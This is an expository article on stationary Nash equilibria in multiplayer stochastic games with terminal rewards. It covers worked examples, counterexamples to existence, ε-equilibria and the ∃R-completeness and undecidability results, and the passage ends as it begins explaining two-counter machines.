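# Stationary Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games with Terminal Rewards: Existence and Complexity

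## What is a stationary equilibrium in a game with terminal rewards?

In a game with terminal rewards, several players share a token that moves along the arrows of a finite graph. At some nodes a player chooses which arrow the token follows next, and at others chance does. Players receive rewards only when the token reaches a node with no outgoing arrows, which ends the game. Each such node specifies a reward for each player. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of one strategy for each player such that no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. It is stationary when every strategy depends only on the token's current node, not on the route it took there.

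John Nash published his concept of equilibrium in 1951. Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games, in which players and chance together move a system from state to state, in 1953. Hugh Everett studied the case where rewards come only at the end in 1957, under the name "recursive games". Computer scientists came to the subject from verification, which means proving that a program or device behaves as it should. They had long modelled a system and its surroundings as two opponents, one trying to meet a specification and the other trying to violate it. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011) point out in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* that this model doesn't fit a system made of several components with their own objectives. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, gives the example of an electricity grid, where the operator, the consumers and the company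 that runs a hydroelectric dam want different things without being enemies. A protocol for balancing the grid, whose formal counterpart is an equilibrium, works only if the dam company cannot profit by generating power that nobody requested.

### The game

*∃R-Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (Hansen and Sølvsten, 2020) defines an m-player game on a finite directed graph with one marked initial node. Each node with outgoing arrows belongs either to one of the players or to chance, and a chance node has a fixed probability for each of its arrows. A node without outgoing arrows is a terminal. Each terminal t has a reward uᵢ(t) for each player i, which Player i receives if play reaches t. If play continues forever without reaching a terminal, every player receives 0.

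If all rewards are positive, endless play is the worst outcome for everyone, but if some are negative, a player may prefer to keep the token moving forever to avoid a loss.

Only one player moves at a time, and all players can see the token. In concurrent games such as rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, players choose simultaneously. A game without chance nodes is called deterministic, although players may still randomize their moves. A game whose graph has no cycles is called acyclic, and every play of it ends. The literature has several names for the whole class, including "recursive games" and "simple stochastic games".

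A two-player game with five nodes illustrates the definitions. Player 1 owns the initial node, a, and can either stop, which sends the token to a terminal with rewards (1/2, 0), or pass, which sends it to node b. Player 2 owns b and chooses between two terminals, with rewards (1, 1) and (0, 1). The first number in each pair is Player 1's reward. Once the token reaches b, Player 2 gets 1 either way, but Player 1's reward depends on Player 2's choice.

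A chance node that leads to (1, 0) or (0, 0) with probability 1/2 each can replace the terminal (1/2, 0) without changing the expected rewards. Ummels and Wojtczak use this device to restrict rewards to 0 and 1, so that a player's expected payoff is their probability of winning.

### Strategies, with and without memory

A player's strategy gives a probability for each arrow leaving the player's current node, and these probabilities may depend on the whole route the token took to get there. A strategy is pure if it always puts probability 1 on a single arrow, and stationary if it uses the same probabilities every time the token is at a given node, whatever happened before. A positional strategy is both pure and stationary, so it chooses one fixed arrow at each of the player's nodes. A finite-state strategy may depend on the past only through a memory with a fixed, finite number of states,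 which the player updates as the token moves. A stationary strategy is a finite-state strategy with one memory state. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player.

In the example, a stationary strategy for Player 1 is the probability q of passing at a, and a stationary strategy for Player 2 is the probability p of choosing (1, 1) at b. The positional strategies are q = 0 and q = 1 for Player 1, and p = 0 and p = 1 for Player 2. Memory would add nothing, since the token can reach b by only one route.

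Memory would make a difference if b had a third arrow leading back to a. Player 2 could then return the token on the first visit to b and choose (1, 1) on the second, using two memory states. No stationary strategy can do this, because it must use the same probabilities on every visit, such as returning the token half the time.

### What a profile pays

Once every player has chosen a stationary strategy, each node has fixed probabilities for its outgoing arrows, so the token's movement is a Markov chain. *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini, 2025) defines a Markov chain as a game with zero players. Player i's expected payoff is the sum, over all terminals, of the probability that the token ends there times Player i's reward there.

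Nobody needs to list the routes one by one to find it. Write x(v) for the payoff that Player i can expect when the token starts at node v. At a terminal, x(t) = uᵢ(t). At any other node, x(v) is the average of the values at the next nodes, weighted by the probabilities of the arrows. This gives one linear equation for each node. For Player 1 in the example,

x(b) = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p,

x(a) = (1 − q) · 1/2 + q · x(b) = (1 − q)/2 + qp.

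For Player 2 the value at b is 1, so the value at a is q.

A cycle makes the equations refer to one another, but they are still linear. Suppose that Player 2 does have the third arrow and returns the token to a with probability r. Then x(b) = p + r · x(a), and substituting this into the equation for a gives

x(a) = ((1 − q)/2 + qp) / (1 − qr).

If Player 1 always passes and Player 2 returns the token half the time, chooses (1, 1) a quarter of the time and (0, 1) a quarter of the time, the formula gives (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. This is correct because the two ways of ending are equally likely in every round. If q = r = 1, the token circulates forever and the equations reduce to x(a) = x(b), which holds for any common value. By convention, endless play gives a reward of 0, so the value is 0 at every node from which the token has no chance of reaching a terminal. With those values fixed, the equations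 for the remaining nodes have exactly one solution.

### When a profile is an equilibrium

Write τ for a strategy profile, Uᵢ(τ) for Player i's expected payoff under it, and (τ₋ᵢ; σ) for the profile in which Player i switches to the strategy σ and everybody else stays put. Then τ is a Nash equilibrium if

Uᵢ(τ₋ᵢ; σ) ≤ Uᵢ(τ) for every player i and every strategy σ of Player i.

The condition covers infinitely many strategies σ, including those with unlimited memory, but it is still straightforward to check when the other players' strategies are stationary. Once those strategies are fixed, the other players' nodes behave exactly like chance nodes. This leaves a game with one player and chance, called a Markov decision process, which is a standard model in operations research. Player i now faces the same situation at every visit to a given node, so an arrow that is best on one visit is best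 on all of them, and randomising between arrows yields an average that cannot exceed the best of them. Player i therefore has an optimal positional strategy, and its expected reward can be computed in polynomial time by linear programming, a routine optimisation method.

A stationary profile is therefore an equilibrium if no player can gain by switching to a positional strategy. This is why Asadi and colleagues can consider only stationary deviations without changing which stationary profiles count as equilibria. For strategies that may have memory, Ummels and Wojtczak prove the weaker result that it is enough to rule out gains from pure deviations.

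In the original example, without the returning arrow, fixing q gives Player 2 a Markov decision process in which both arrows from b have reward 1. Player 2's expected total reward is q whatever p is, so every p is a best reply. If p is fixed instead, Player 1 gets 1/2 by stopping and an expected reward of p by passing. Player 1's only best reply is therefore to stop if p is below 1/2 and to pass if p is above 1/2. At p = 1/2, any mixture of the two is a best reply.

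| Player 2 chooses (1, 1) with probability | Player 1's best replies | Equilibrium payoffs | Player 1 gets at least 3/4 and Player 2 gets 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 1/2 | stop (q = 0) | (1/2, 0) | no |
| p = 1/2 | any q | (1/2, q) | no |
| 1/2 < p < 3/4 | pass (q = 1) | (p, 1) | no |
| p ≥ 3/4 | pass (q = 1) | (p, 1) | yes |

This game has infinitely many stationary equilibria. In one, both players use positional strategies, Player 1 stops, and the payoffs are (1/2, 0). In another, p = 1, Player 1 passes, and both players receive 1. Both players prefer the second outcome, but the first is also stable because Player 1 will not pass while p is low, and Player 2 cannot gain by raising p alone when the token never reaches b. In general, a player who randomises at a node the token can reach must be indifferent between the arrows in use, and the other players' probabilities must create that indifference,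 as the row for p = 1/2 illustrates.

### Equilibria that survive every history

The Nash condition applies only to play from the initial node, so it barely constrains what players plan to do at nodes the token never visits. Brice gives the example of two people, Adélaïde and Barthélémy, who can sign a document one after the other and earn money only if both sign. Both signing is a Nash equilibrium, and so is neither ever signing, since one signature alone earns nothing. But the second equilibrium assumes that Barthélémy would refuse even after Adélaïde had signed, against his own interest, which game theorists call a non-credible threat.

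Reinhard Selten's 1965 remedy is the subgame-perfect equilibrium, a profile that remains a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. This is simple to check for a stationary profile in a game with terminal rewards, because the strategies and rewards depend only on the current node. It is enough to test the Nash condition with each node the token could reach as the starting node.

Every equilibrium in the table is subgame-perfect, because Player 2 gets 1 at b whatever the value of p. If the terminal reward (0, 1) is changed to (0, 0), stopping with p = 0 is still a Nash equilibrium with payoffs (1/2, 0). But it is no longer subgame-perfect, because Player 2 would prefer (1, 1) if the token reached b. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the changed game, Player 1 passes and Player 2 chooses (1, 1).

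### Payoff demands and the two decision problems

Subgame perfection removes some bad equilibria but not all of them, and in the original example it removes none. A protocol designer usually wants an equilibrium that is good enough, which can be defined using payoff demands. These are a list L = (L₁, …, Lₘ) with one minimum payoff for each player, and a profile τ meets them if Uᵢ(τ) ≥ Lᵢ for every i. With the demands (3/4, 1), Player 2 must receive 1, which forces q = 1, and Player 1 must receive at least 3/4, which then forces p ≥ 3/4. All profiles with q = 1 and p between 3/4 and 1 are equilibria, so these are exactly the equilibria that meet the demands.

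Some writers, including Brice, Ummels and Wojtczak, also allow upper bounds on payoffs. These bounds can make randomisation necessary. If Player 1's payoff must be exactly 3/4 and Player 2's must be 1, the only solution is q = 1 and p = 3/4, which is not a positional profile. Bounds can also rule out every equilibrium even though some profile satisfies them. If Player 1 must get at most 1/4 and Player 2 must get 1, the profile q = 1, p = 1/4 satisfies the bounds, but it is not an equilibrium because Player 1 would gain by stopping.

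Building demands into the question is useful in practice because an algorithm that finds some equilibrium may not find one that meets them. Ummels and Wojtczak observe that an earlier algorithm for games of this sort may return an equilibrium in which every player loses with certainty, even when the same game has another in which every player wins with certainty.

Two yes-or-no questions follow, and the theory of these games is largely about how hard they are.

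- **The existence problem:** given a game, does it have any stationary Nash equilibrium?
- **The constrained existence problem:** given a game and payoff demands L, does it have a stationary Nash equilibrium τ with Uᵢ(τ) ≥ Lᵢ for every player i?

Both answers are easy to find by hand for the five-node game. For games in general, Hansen and Sølvsten proved that the constrained existence problem is ∃R-complete.

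### How to read the complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies decision problems, which are questions with a yes-or-no answer, by how the computing resources needed to solve them grow with input size. The size of an input is the number of bits needed to write it down. For a game, the input consists of the graph, the chance probabilities, the rewards and any demands. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input size.

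NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, though finding the certificate may take very long. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The certificate is a setting that makes the formula true. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes all of NP because an algorithm can try every possible certificate in turn, reusing the same memory for each.

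A reduction from one problem to another is a polynomial-time translation of every input of the first into an input of the second with the same answer. For example, the existence problem reduces to the constrained existence problem. The reduction leaves the game unchanged and sets each player's demand to the smallest amount the player could receive, which is the smaller of 0 and their lowest reward. Every equilibrium meets these demands, so the two problems have the same answer, and an algorithm for the constrained problem would also solve the existence problem. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class.

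The class ∃R, read "exists R", takes its name from the existential theory of the reals. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, define it as the set of all problems that reduce to one question: does a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients have a solution in real numbers? Their small example is the system

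x² = 2 and x < y.

It has a solution, for instance x = √2 and y = 2, so the answer is yes. Inequalities are not essential, because we can replace x < y with the equation (y − x)z² = 1, which has a real solution z exactly when y − x is positive.

The example suggests why ∃R may be larger than NP. The natural certificate for this system is the pair (x, y), but √2 is irrational, so we can't write it out in full. We could instead describe it as the positive number whose square is 2, but no one has found descriptions that are short and quick to check for every system. Solutions can also be very large. The equations x₀ = 2, x₁ = x₀², x₂ = x₁² and so on, up to x₃₀ = x₂₉², fit on a few lines, but they force x₃₀ to equal 2 raised to the power 2³⁰, which has more than a billion binary digits.

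Every problem in NP belongs to ∃R, because polynomials can express satisfiability. Schaefer and colleagues translate "(p or not q or r) and (not p or not r)" into the condition that real numbers p, q and r satisfy (p = 1 or q = 0 or r = 1) and (p = 0 or r = 0). John Canny showed in 1988 that polynomial memory is enough to decide whether a polynomial system has a real solution, so ∃R contains NP and lies inside PSPACE. Its exact position between them is still unknown, according to *Some structural complexity results for ∃ℝ* (2025). Schaefer and colleagues say most researchers think NP and ∃R differ, though no one has proved it.

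Such gaps are normal in the field. Even P ≠ NP has not been proved. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) still called P ≠ NP a conjecture in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

No algorithm can solve an undecidable problem correctly on every input, however much time and memory it uses. Yuri Matiyasevich's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, as x² = 2 does not. If the unknowns may be any real numbers, the question is decidable, and Alfred Tarski published a method for it in 1948.

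Hansen and Sølvsten's theorem shows that the constrained existence problem is in ∃R and is ∃R-hard. Membership in ∃R means that an algorithm can decide the problem using a polynomial amount of memory. Hardness means that if stationary equilibria meeting given demands always had short, quickly checkable certificates, then so would all solvable systems of polynomial equations, and NP would equal ∃R.

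## Does a stationary equilibrium always exist?

Whether a terminal-reward game has a stationary equilibrium depends largely on its cycles. An acyclic game always has one, and backward induction finds it. An acyclic graph has a node whose arrows all lead to terminals. If a player owns that node, they pick the arrow with their highest reward. If it is a chance node, each player's payoff there is their expected reward. Either way, every player's payoff at the node is now fixed, so the node can be treated as a terminal, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the initial node. Each choice is best given the later choices, so the result is a positional subgame-perfect equilibrium.

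In the five-node game, backward induction gives the equilibrium with payoffs (1, 1) or the one with payoffs (1/2, 0), depending on how Player 2 breaks the tie at b.

On a cycle, the payoff at each node depends on the payoff at the next, so backward induction has nowhere to start.

### Threats need memory

Ummels and Wojtczak prove that if all rewards are 0 or 1, every game, even one with cycles, has a pure equilibrium in which each player needs only a finite memory of the past. Their proof uses the value of a node for Player i, which is the highest probability of winning that Player i can guarantee from there when all the other players cooperate against them. In this two-sided contest, both sides have positional strategies that are optimal from every node.

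In the equilibrium, each player starts by following a positional strategy that guarantees their own value from every node. If Player j ever takes a different arrow, all the others switch permanently to their best joint strategy against Player j. Suppose Player j deviates at node v by moving to node w. The others then hold Player j to at most the value of w. The value of w is at most the value of v, because Player j owns v and could always move to w. Player j would have got at least the value of v by following the original strategy, so Player j gains nothing by deviating.

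An earlier proof by Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński (2004) had a gap, which Ummels and Wojtczak illustrate with a small game. Player 1 can either end the game with rewards (0, 0) or move to a node where Player 2 chooses between (1, 0) and (1, 1). Because Player 1 might end the game, Player 2 can guarantee only a reward of 0 from the start, so even a strategy that chooses (1, 0) is optimal from there. But no equilibrium has rewards (1, 0), because Player 2 would choose (1, 1) once the game reached that node. Ummels and Wojtczak repair the proof by requiring strategies that remain optimal after every history.

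The threats work only if the players remember who departed from the plan. In another of Ummels and Wojtczak's examples, Player 1 can pass the token to Player 2 or Player 3. Player 2 can end the game with rewards (0, 0, 1) or pass the token to Player 3. Player 3 can end the game with rewards (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0).

With memory, Player 3 can win for certain by threatening to reward whichever of the other two did not hand over the token. A stationary strategy cannot depend on who handed it over. If Player 3 chooses (0, 1, 0) with any positive probability, Player 2 prefers handing over the token to ending the game with 0. If Player 3 never chooses it, Player 1 wins by handing over the token at once. So although the game is acyclic and has stationary equilibria, Player 3 wins in none of them. A game with cycles may have no stationary equilibrium.

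### Three players on a cycle

Jeroen Kuipers and colleagues published such a game in 2009, and Endre Boros and Vladimir Gurvich had described a similar one in 2003. A chance node gives the token to Player 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each. The player with the token can leave, which ends the game, or pass it on. Player 1 passes to Player 2, Player 2 to Player 3, and Player 3 back to Player 1. The rewards depend on who leaves:

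| Who leaves | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Player 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

Each player does best if the next player in the circle leaves and worst if the player after that leaves. If nobody ever leaves, everyone gets 0.

Suppose a stationary equilibrium exists, and let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities with which the players pass. The game looks the same from each player's position, so we can assume p₂ is the smallest. The following steps lead to a contradiction.

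1. If p₂ = 1, everybody always passes and gets 0, and any player would gain by leaving for 1/3. So p₂ is less than 1.
2. If Player 1 always passes, either Player 2 leaves and Player 1 gets 1, or Player 3 leaves and Player 1 gets 0. Player 1's expected payoff is (1 − p₂)/(1 − p₂p₃). This is at least 1/2, because p₂ ≤ p₃ and the token reaches Player 2 first. Leaving pays only 1/3, so p₁ = 1.
3. If Player 3 passes, Player 1 passes too, and then either Player 2 leaves, which pays Player 3 nothing, or the token comes back to Player 3. Leaving at once for 1/3 is better, so p₃ = 0.
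4. Since p₂ is the smallest, it must be 0 as well, which means that Player 2 leaves for 1/3. But if Player 2 passed, Player 3 would leave and Player 2 would get 1.

So no stationary profile is an equilibrium. The threat construction gives an equilibrium with memory. Each player leaves if chance gives them the token, and has an expected payoff of 4/9. If Player 1 passes instead, Player 2 also passes and Player 3 leaves, so Player 1 gets 0 instead of 1/3. Players 2 and 3 face the corresponding threats. Player 2 must leave when the token comes from chance and pass when it comes from Player 1, which no stationary strategy can do.

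The chance node is essential to this example. If the token always started with Player 1, there would be a stationary equilibrium in which Player 1 leaves, Player 2 passes and Player 3 leaves. Player 3 would gain by passing if the token started at Player 3's node, but the token never reaches it. With the random start, the token can reach every node, so in equilibrium each player's choice must be optimal at their own node. Hansen and Sølvsten later used the game as a gadget in a hardness proof.

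### A counterexample without chance

*A three-person chess-like game without Nash equilibria* (Boros, Gurvich and colleagues, 2016) gives a deterministic game with no stationary equilibrium. It has seven nodes, including three terminals. Player 1 starts at node a and moves to b or d. Player 2 can end the game at t₁ or move to c from b, and can end the game at t₂ or move to d from c. Player 3 can end the game at t₃ from d or move back to c, which creates the game's only cycle.

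Their theorem covers any rewards that rank the outcomes in a certain way. These rewards are one example:

| Outcome | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| t₂ | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| t₃ | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| endless play | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Boros and colleagues go through six cases to rule out every stationary profile, including randomised ones. With these rewards, three cases are enough.

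**Player 3 always moves back to c, and Player 2 always moves from c to d.** Once the token reaches the cycle, it stays there forever, which gives Player 1 a higher payoff than t₁. Player 1 therefore makes sure the token gets there if there is any risk of t₁. But then Player 2 gets 0 and could get 1 by choosing t₂.

**Player 3 always moves back to c, but Player 2 sometimes chooses t₂ there.** Every token that reaches the cycle ends at t₂. Player 1 can reach t₂ by moving to d, so Player 1 never accepts any chance of t₁. If the token ever visits b, Player 2 would gain by choosing t₁, with a payoff of 2 instead of 1 at t₂. If Player 1 always moves straight to d, Player 3 would gain by choosing t₃, with a payoff of −1 instead of −2.

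**Player 3 sometimes chooses t₃.** Player 2 can then make t₃ certain by always moving towards d. Since t₃ is Player 2's favourite outcome, it must be certain in any equilibrium. If Player 2 always moves from c to d, Player 3 would gain by moving back every time, because endless play gives a reward of 0 instead of −1. So Player 2 must sometimes choose t₂ at c. Since t₃ is certain, the token must then never reach c. Player 1 must therefore move straight to d, where Player 3 ends the game at t₃. Player 1 then gets −2, the worst reward, and would gain by moving to b, which gives some chance of t₁ or t₂.

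One bit of memory is enough for an equilibrium here too. Player 1 moves to b and Player 2 chooses t₁. If the token reaches d directly from Player 1, Player 3 chooses t₃, and if it comes through Player 2, Player 3 always moves it back. By deviating, Player 1 would get −2 instead of −1, and Player 2 would get at most 1 instead of 2.

This example shows that a stationary equilibrium can fail to exist even without chance, but it uses negative rewards. Players 1 and 3 each prefer endless play to two of the three terminals. Gurvich (2021), in *On Nash-solvability of finite n-person deterministic graphical games; Catch 22*, reports that in computer searches every deterministic game without a positional equilibrium had at least two such players, and conjectures that this always holds. It was still open in 2021 whether a deterministic game with three or more players must have a positional equilibrium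 when everyone likes endless play least. Boros and colleagues show that every two-player deterministic game has a positional equilibrium, whatever the rewards.

### Two players who want to stay safe

Two players are enough for a counterexample if the game has chance nodes. In *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (2019), Hansen and Raskin study games in which each player has a set of safe nodes and wins if the token never leaves it. Piercesare Secchi and William Sudderth had proved in 2002 that these games always have an equilibrium in which the players remember only who has already lost. Hansen and Raskin settled the open question of whether the players need that memory by giving a two-player game with no stationary equilibrium.

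In their game, two players take turns to continue or try to quit. An attempt to quit succeeds with probability 3/4, and otherwise the turn passes. If Player 1 tries, both players win with probability 1/2 and both lose with probability 1/4. If Player 2 tries, both win with probability 1/4 and both lose with probability 1/2. Each time Player 2 continues, Player 2 loses immediately with probability 1/4, but play goes on for Player 1. If neither player ever tries to quit, Player 1 wins and Player 2 loses with probability 1.

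This very small example shows the same circularity, though it is not quite a terminal-reward game because Player 2 can lose before play ends. Let p₁ and p₂ be the players' probabilities of trying to quit on each turn.

- If p₂ = 0, Player 1 wins for certain by never quitting. Player 2 then loses for certain and would do better to quit.
- If p₂ is positive, somebody eventually quits. Player 1 would rather be the one to do so, because Player 1's successful attempts are wins two times out of three and Player 2's only one time out of three. So p₁ = 1. But if Player 1 always tries to quit, Player 2 does better by continuing. Between one of Player 2's turns and the next, both options lead to a win with probability 6/16, but quitting leads to a loss with probability 9/16 and continuing with probability only 7/16. The rest is the chance of another turn.

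The players can fix the problem by remembering whether Player 2 has already lost. In one equilibrium, they try to quit with probabilities 4/7 and 1/4 until Player 2 loses, and then neither ever quits. Player 1 wins with probability 2/3 and Player 2 with probability 1/2. The equilibrium depends on Player 2 being willing to switch strategies after losing, when Player 2 has nothing left at stake.

A two-player example of this kind must involve chance. Hansen and Raskin point out that every deterministic two-player game in which each player wants either to reach a set of nodes or to stay inside one has a positional equilibrium.

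### When players only win or lose, and chance plays no part

*Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (Alluwaym, Main and Schewe, July 2026) extended this positive result to any number of players. It proves that a deterministic game always has a stationary subgame-perfect equilibrium if each player has one of three kinds of objective, which may differ between players. A reachability objective is to visit a target node at least once, a safety objective is never to visit an unsafe node, and a Muller objective depends on exactly which nodes the token visits infinitely often. The theorem covers Muller objectives in which, for each winning set of nodes, either all its subsets or all its supersets are also winning. In the equilibrium, each player wins with probability 0 or 1 from every node, and an algorithm finds the equilibrium in polynomial time.

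The algorithm works backwards, like backward induction, but it starts from a group of nodes instead of a single node. It looks for a leaf component, which is a group of nodes where the token can get from any node to any other but can't leave the group. A terminal counts as a leaf component with one node.

For players with reachability and safety objectives, the algorithm then proceeds as follows.

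1. In a leaf component, it provisionally lets every player choose among their arrows with equal probability. The token then visits every node of the component again and again, so every player with a target there wins, and every player with an unsafe node there loses.
2. A player with a safety objective may be able to avoid this loss alone, by keeping the token in a safe part of the component whatever the others do. If so, the algorithm fixes that player's safe choices, deletes the player's other arrows in that part, and looks for a leaf component again. Otherwise it makes the random choices final and labels each node with the players who win from it.
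3. It then works outwards. If a player owns an unlabelled node with an arrow to a node from which they win, the player takes it. If an arrow leads to a node from which its owner loses, the algorithm deletes it, unless it is the owner's last arrow, in which case the owner has to take it.
4. If unlabelled nodes remain and none of these steps applies, the deletions have created a new leaf component, and the algorithm starts again from there.

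No player can gain by deviating from the profile, because a player who wins with probability 1 can't do better and a player who loses has no arrow that leads to a win. Every deleted exit led to a node from which the exit's owner already loses. Later choices can't change this, because a safe part of a component stays safe when other players use fewer of their arrows.

Random choices allow the token to visit every node of a component without anyone remembering which nodes it has visited. Alluwaym and colleagues use six players in a circle to show that positional strategies are not always enough for an equilibrium. Each player passes the token to one of their two neighbours. Three players, in alternate places, want the token to get beyond their neighbours, and the other three want it never to do so. If the first three all pass anticlockwise, the others do best to pass clockwise, which keeps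 the token moving back and forth between two players. But any of the first three would then win by passing clockwise. Every other positional profile is also not an equilibrium from at least one starting node. If everyone passes at random, the token visits the whole circle, and no single player can prevent this.

Alluwaym and colleagues prove that a positional subgame-perfect equilibrium exists when every target and every unsafe node is a terminal, so players don't need to randomise. This covers every deterministic terminal-reward game in which each player's rewards are either all in {0, 1} or all in {0, −1}.

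The theorem doesn't contradict the deterministic counterexample of Boros and colleagues, because the rewards there aren't limited to winning and losing. Player 2 ranks four different outcomes, and the argument depends on the middle ones. At b, for instance, Player 2 prefers t₃ to t₁ and t₁ to t₂. Chance nodes could turn such rewards into probabilities of winning or losing, but the game would then no longer be deterministic. The theorem doesn't cover the three-player cycle game either, because its rewards also aren't limited to winning and losing.

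The condition on Muller objectives also matters. In an example from Alluwaym and colleagues, two players alternate forever, each choosing between two options at every turn. If only one player keeps using both options, that player loses and the other wins. If both players keep using both, both lose. If each sticks to one option, Player 1 wins when the options match and Player 2 wins when they differ. A player who randomises therefore always gains by settling on the right option, and if neither randomises, the loser gains by switching. The game therefore has no stationary equilibrium, even though it is deterministic and the players only win or lose.

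### Discounting and near-equilibria

John Nash's proof that equilibria exist relies on payoffs that change gradually as the players' probabilities change, but in games with cycles the payoffs can jump. Play never ends if all the players on a cycle pass with probability 1, yet it ends with probability 1 if just one of them has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving each time. Boros and colleagues identify this jump as the reason Nash's theorem doesn't apply.

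Discounting removes the jump by making later rewards count for less, as if every move carried a small risk of ending the game with nothing. In 1964, A. M. Fink and Masayuki Takahashi proved that every discounted game with finitely many players, nodes and choices has a stationary equilibrium, even when players move simultaneously. According to *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games* (2022), this extended Shapley's result for two opponents.

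The three-player cycle game shows why the result doesn't carry over when the discount vanishes. Suppose that each move has a small probability λ of ending the game with reward 0. The discounted game then has a stationary equilibrium in which each player leaves with probability about 3λ, which makes everyone indifferent between leaving and passing. As λ shrinks to 0, so does the probability of leaving. In the limit everybody passes forever, which is not an equilibrium because any player could get 1/3 by leaving.

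A weaker requirement is a stationary ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Hansen and Raskin's two-player game has one for every positive ε. For example, Player 1 always tries to quit and Player 2 tries to quit with probability ε. Player 2's strategy is almost a best reply, and the small chance that Player 2 quits is enough to stop Player 1 from playing on forever.

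Published claims conflict on whether stationary ε-equilibria always exist. Alluwaym and colleagues credit a 2004 paper by Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński with proving that they do in games with reachability objectives, even with chance and simultaneous moves. But Hansen and Raskin list two games that have none for small ε: a three-player game that János Flesch, Frank Thuijsman and Koos Vrieze published in 1996, and a two-player game by Robert Simon. Both games have non-negative rewards, which chance nodes can turn into reachability objectives.

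The three-player cycle game supports Hansen and Raskin. As long as the probabilities of leaving are not all close to zero, payoffs vary continuously, so ε-equilibria would converge to an exact equilibrium as ε shrinks to zero. The game has no exact equilibrium, so the only remaining candidates are profiles in which every player almost always passes. The token then goes round many times, and payoffs depend almost entirely on a₁, a₂ and a₃, the shares of plays that each player ends.

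Player 1 would get a₂/(a₂ + a₃) by never leaving and 1/3 by leaving. Player 1 is willing to end a non-negligible share of the plays only if these are nearly equal, which requires a₃ ≈ 2a₂. The same reasoning for the other two players gives a₁ ≈ 2a₃ and a₂ ≈ 2a₁. Together these give a₁ ≈ 8a₁, which is impossible if all three players end a non-negligible share. With equal shares, for example, each player gets 4/9 but could get about 1/2 by never leaving. If only two players ever leave, one of them would get 1 by always letting the other leave. If only one does, the next player in the circle gets 0 and would rather leave for 1/3. The game therefore has no stationary ε-equilibrium for small enough ε, so the theorem can't hold in the general form that Alluwaym and colleagues report.

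## Why restrict the question to strategies without memory?

If all rewards are 0 or 1 and the players can use memory, every game has an equilibrium, and the threat construction finds one, but it may be a bad one. In Brice's example, two people earn money only if both sign a document. Signing guarantees the first to decide no more than refusing does, because the second might refuse, so the construction can produce the equilibrium in which neither signs. Ummels and Wojtczak noted this weakness in the algorithm of Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński.

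Two players with exactly opposite interests don't face this problem, because all the equilibria of their game have the same payoffs. When players' interests overlap, some equilibria are better than others, and a designer may want one in which as many players as possible win with certainty. In the signing example, requiring that both people earn the money rules out the bad equilibrium.

### What no algorithm can decide

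The constrained existence problem is undecidable if players can use unlimited memory, so it is restricted here to strategies without memory. Under this restriction, an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed to exist.

Ummels and Wojtczak proved undecidability for games with ten players, chance nodes and rewards of 0 and 1, even when the only requirement is that Player 0 wins with probability 1. They also proved that no procedure eventually outputs "yes" for exactly the games that have such an equilibrium. Their earlier paper, *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (2009), proved undecidability only for pure strategies and left the randomised case open.

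The difficulty doesn't come from endless play. Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) observe in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* that the ten-player games in the proof end with probability 1 whatever the players do. According to Brice, the problem is also undecidable for subgame-perfect equilibria.

Other theorems reduce the number of players or remove the chance nodes. *On Pure Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Das, Krishna and colleagues, 2015) lowers the number of players to five for pure strategies. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) removes the chance nodes. In *Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games* (2016), Bouyer, Markey and Stan restate their 2014 theorem, which needs only three players if everyone moves simultaneously.

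| Game | Strategies allowed | Undecidable with | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance nodes, rewards 0 and 1 | any | 10 players | Ummels and Wojtczak |
| Chance nodes, rewards 0 and 1 | pure | 9 players, later 5 | Ummels and Wojtczak, later Das and colleagues |
| Chance nodes, rewards 0 and 1 | randomised, finite memory | 14 players | Ummels and Wojtczak |
| Chance nodes, rewards 0 and 1 | pure, finite memory | 13 players, later 5 | Ummels and Wojtczak, later Das and colleagues |
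| No chance nodes, some negative rewards | any | 14 players | Ummels and Wojtczak |
| No chance nodes, simultaneous moves | any | 3 players | Bouyer and colleagues |

The five-player theorem covers only pure strategies, though Hansen and Sølvsten describe it as an improvement on the ten-player one. In 2026, Henzinger and Thejaswini still gave the number of players as ten for games in which players take turns and may randomise.

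### Writing a computation into the payoffs

The proofs build on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. No algorithm can solve it for all programs, or even for all two-counter machines. A two-counter machine has finitely many states and two counters, which hold whole numbers and start at 0. In each state, it either adds 1 to a counter or tests whether a counter is 0 and subtracts 1 if it is not. It then moves to another state, and it halts if it reaches a state without an instruction. Though simple, these machines can carry out any computation.

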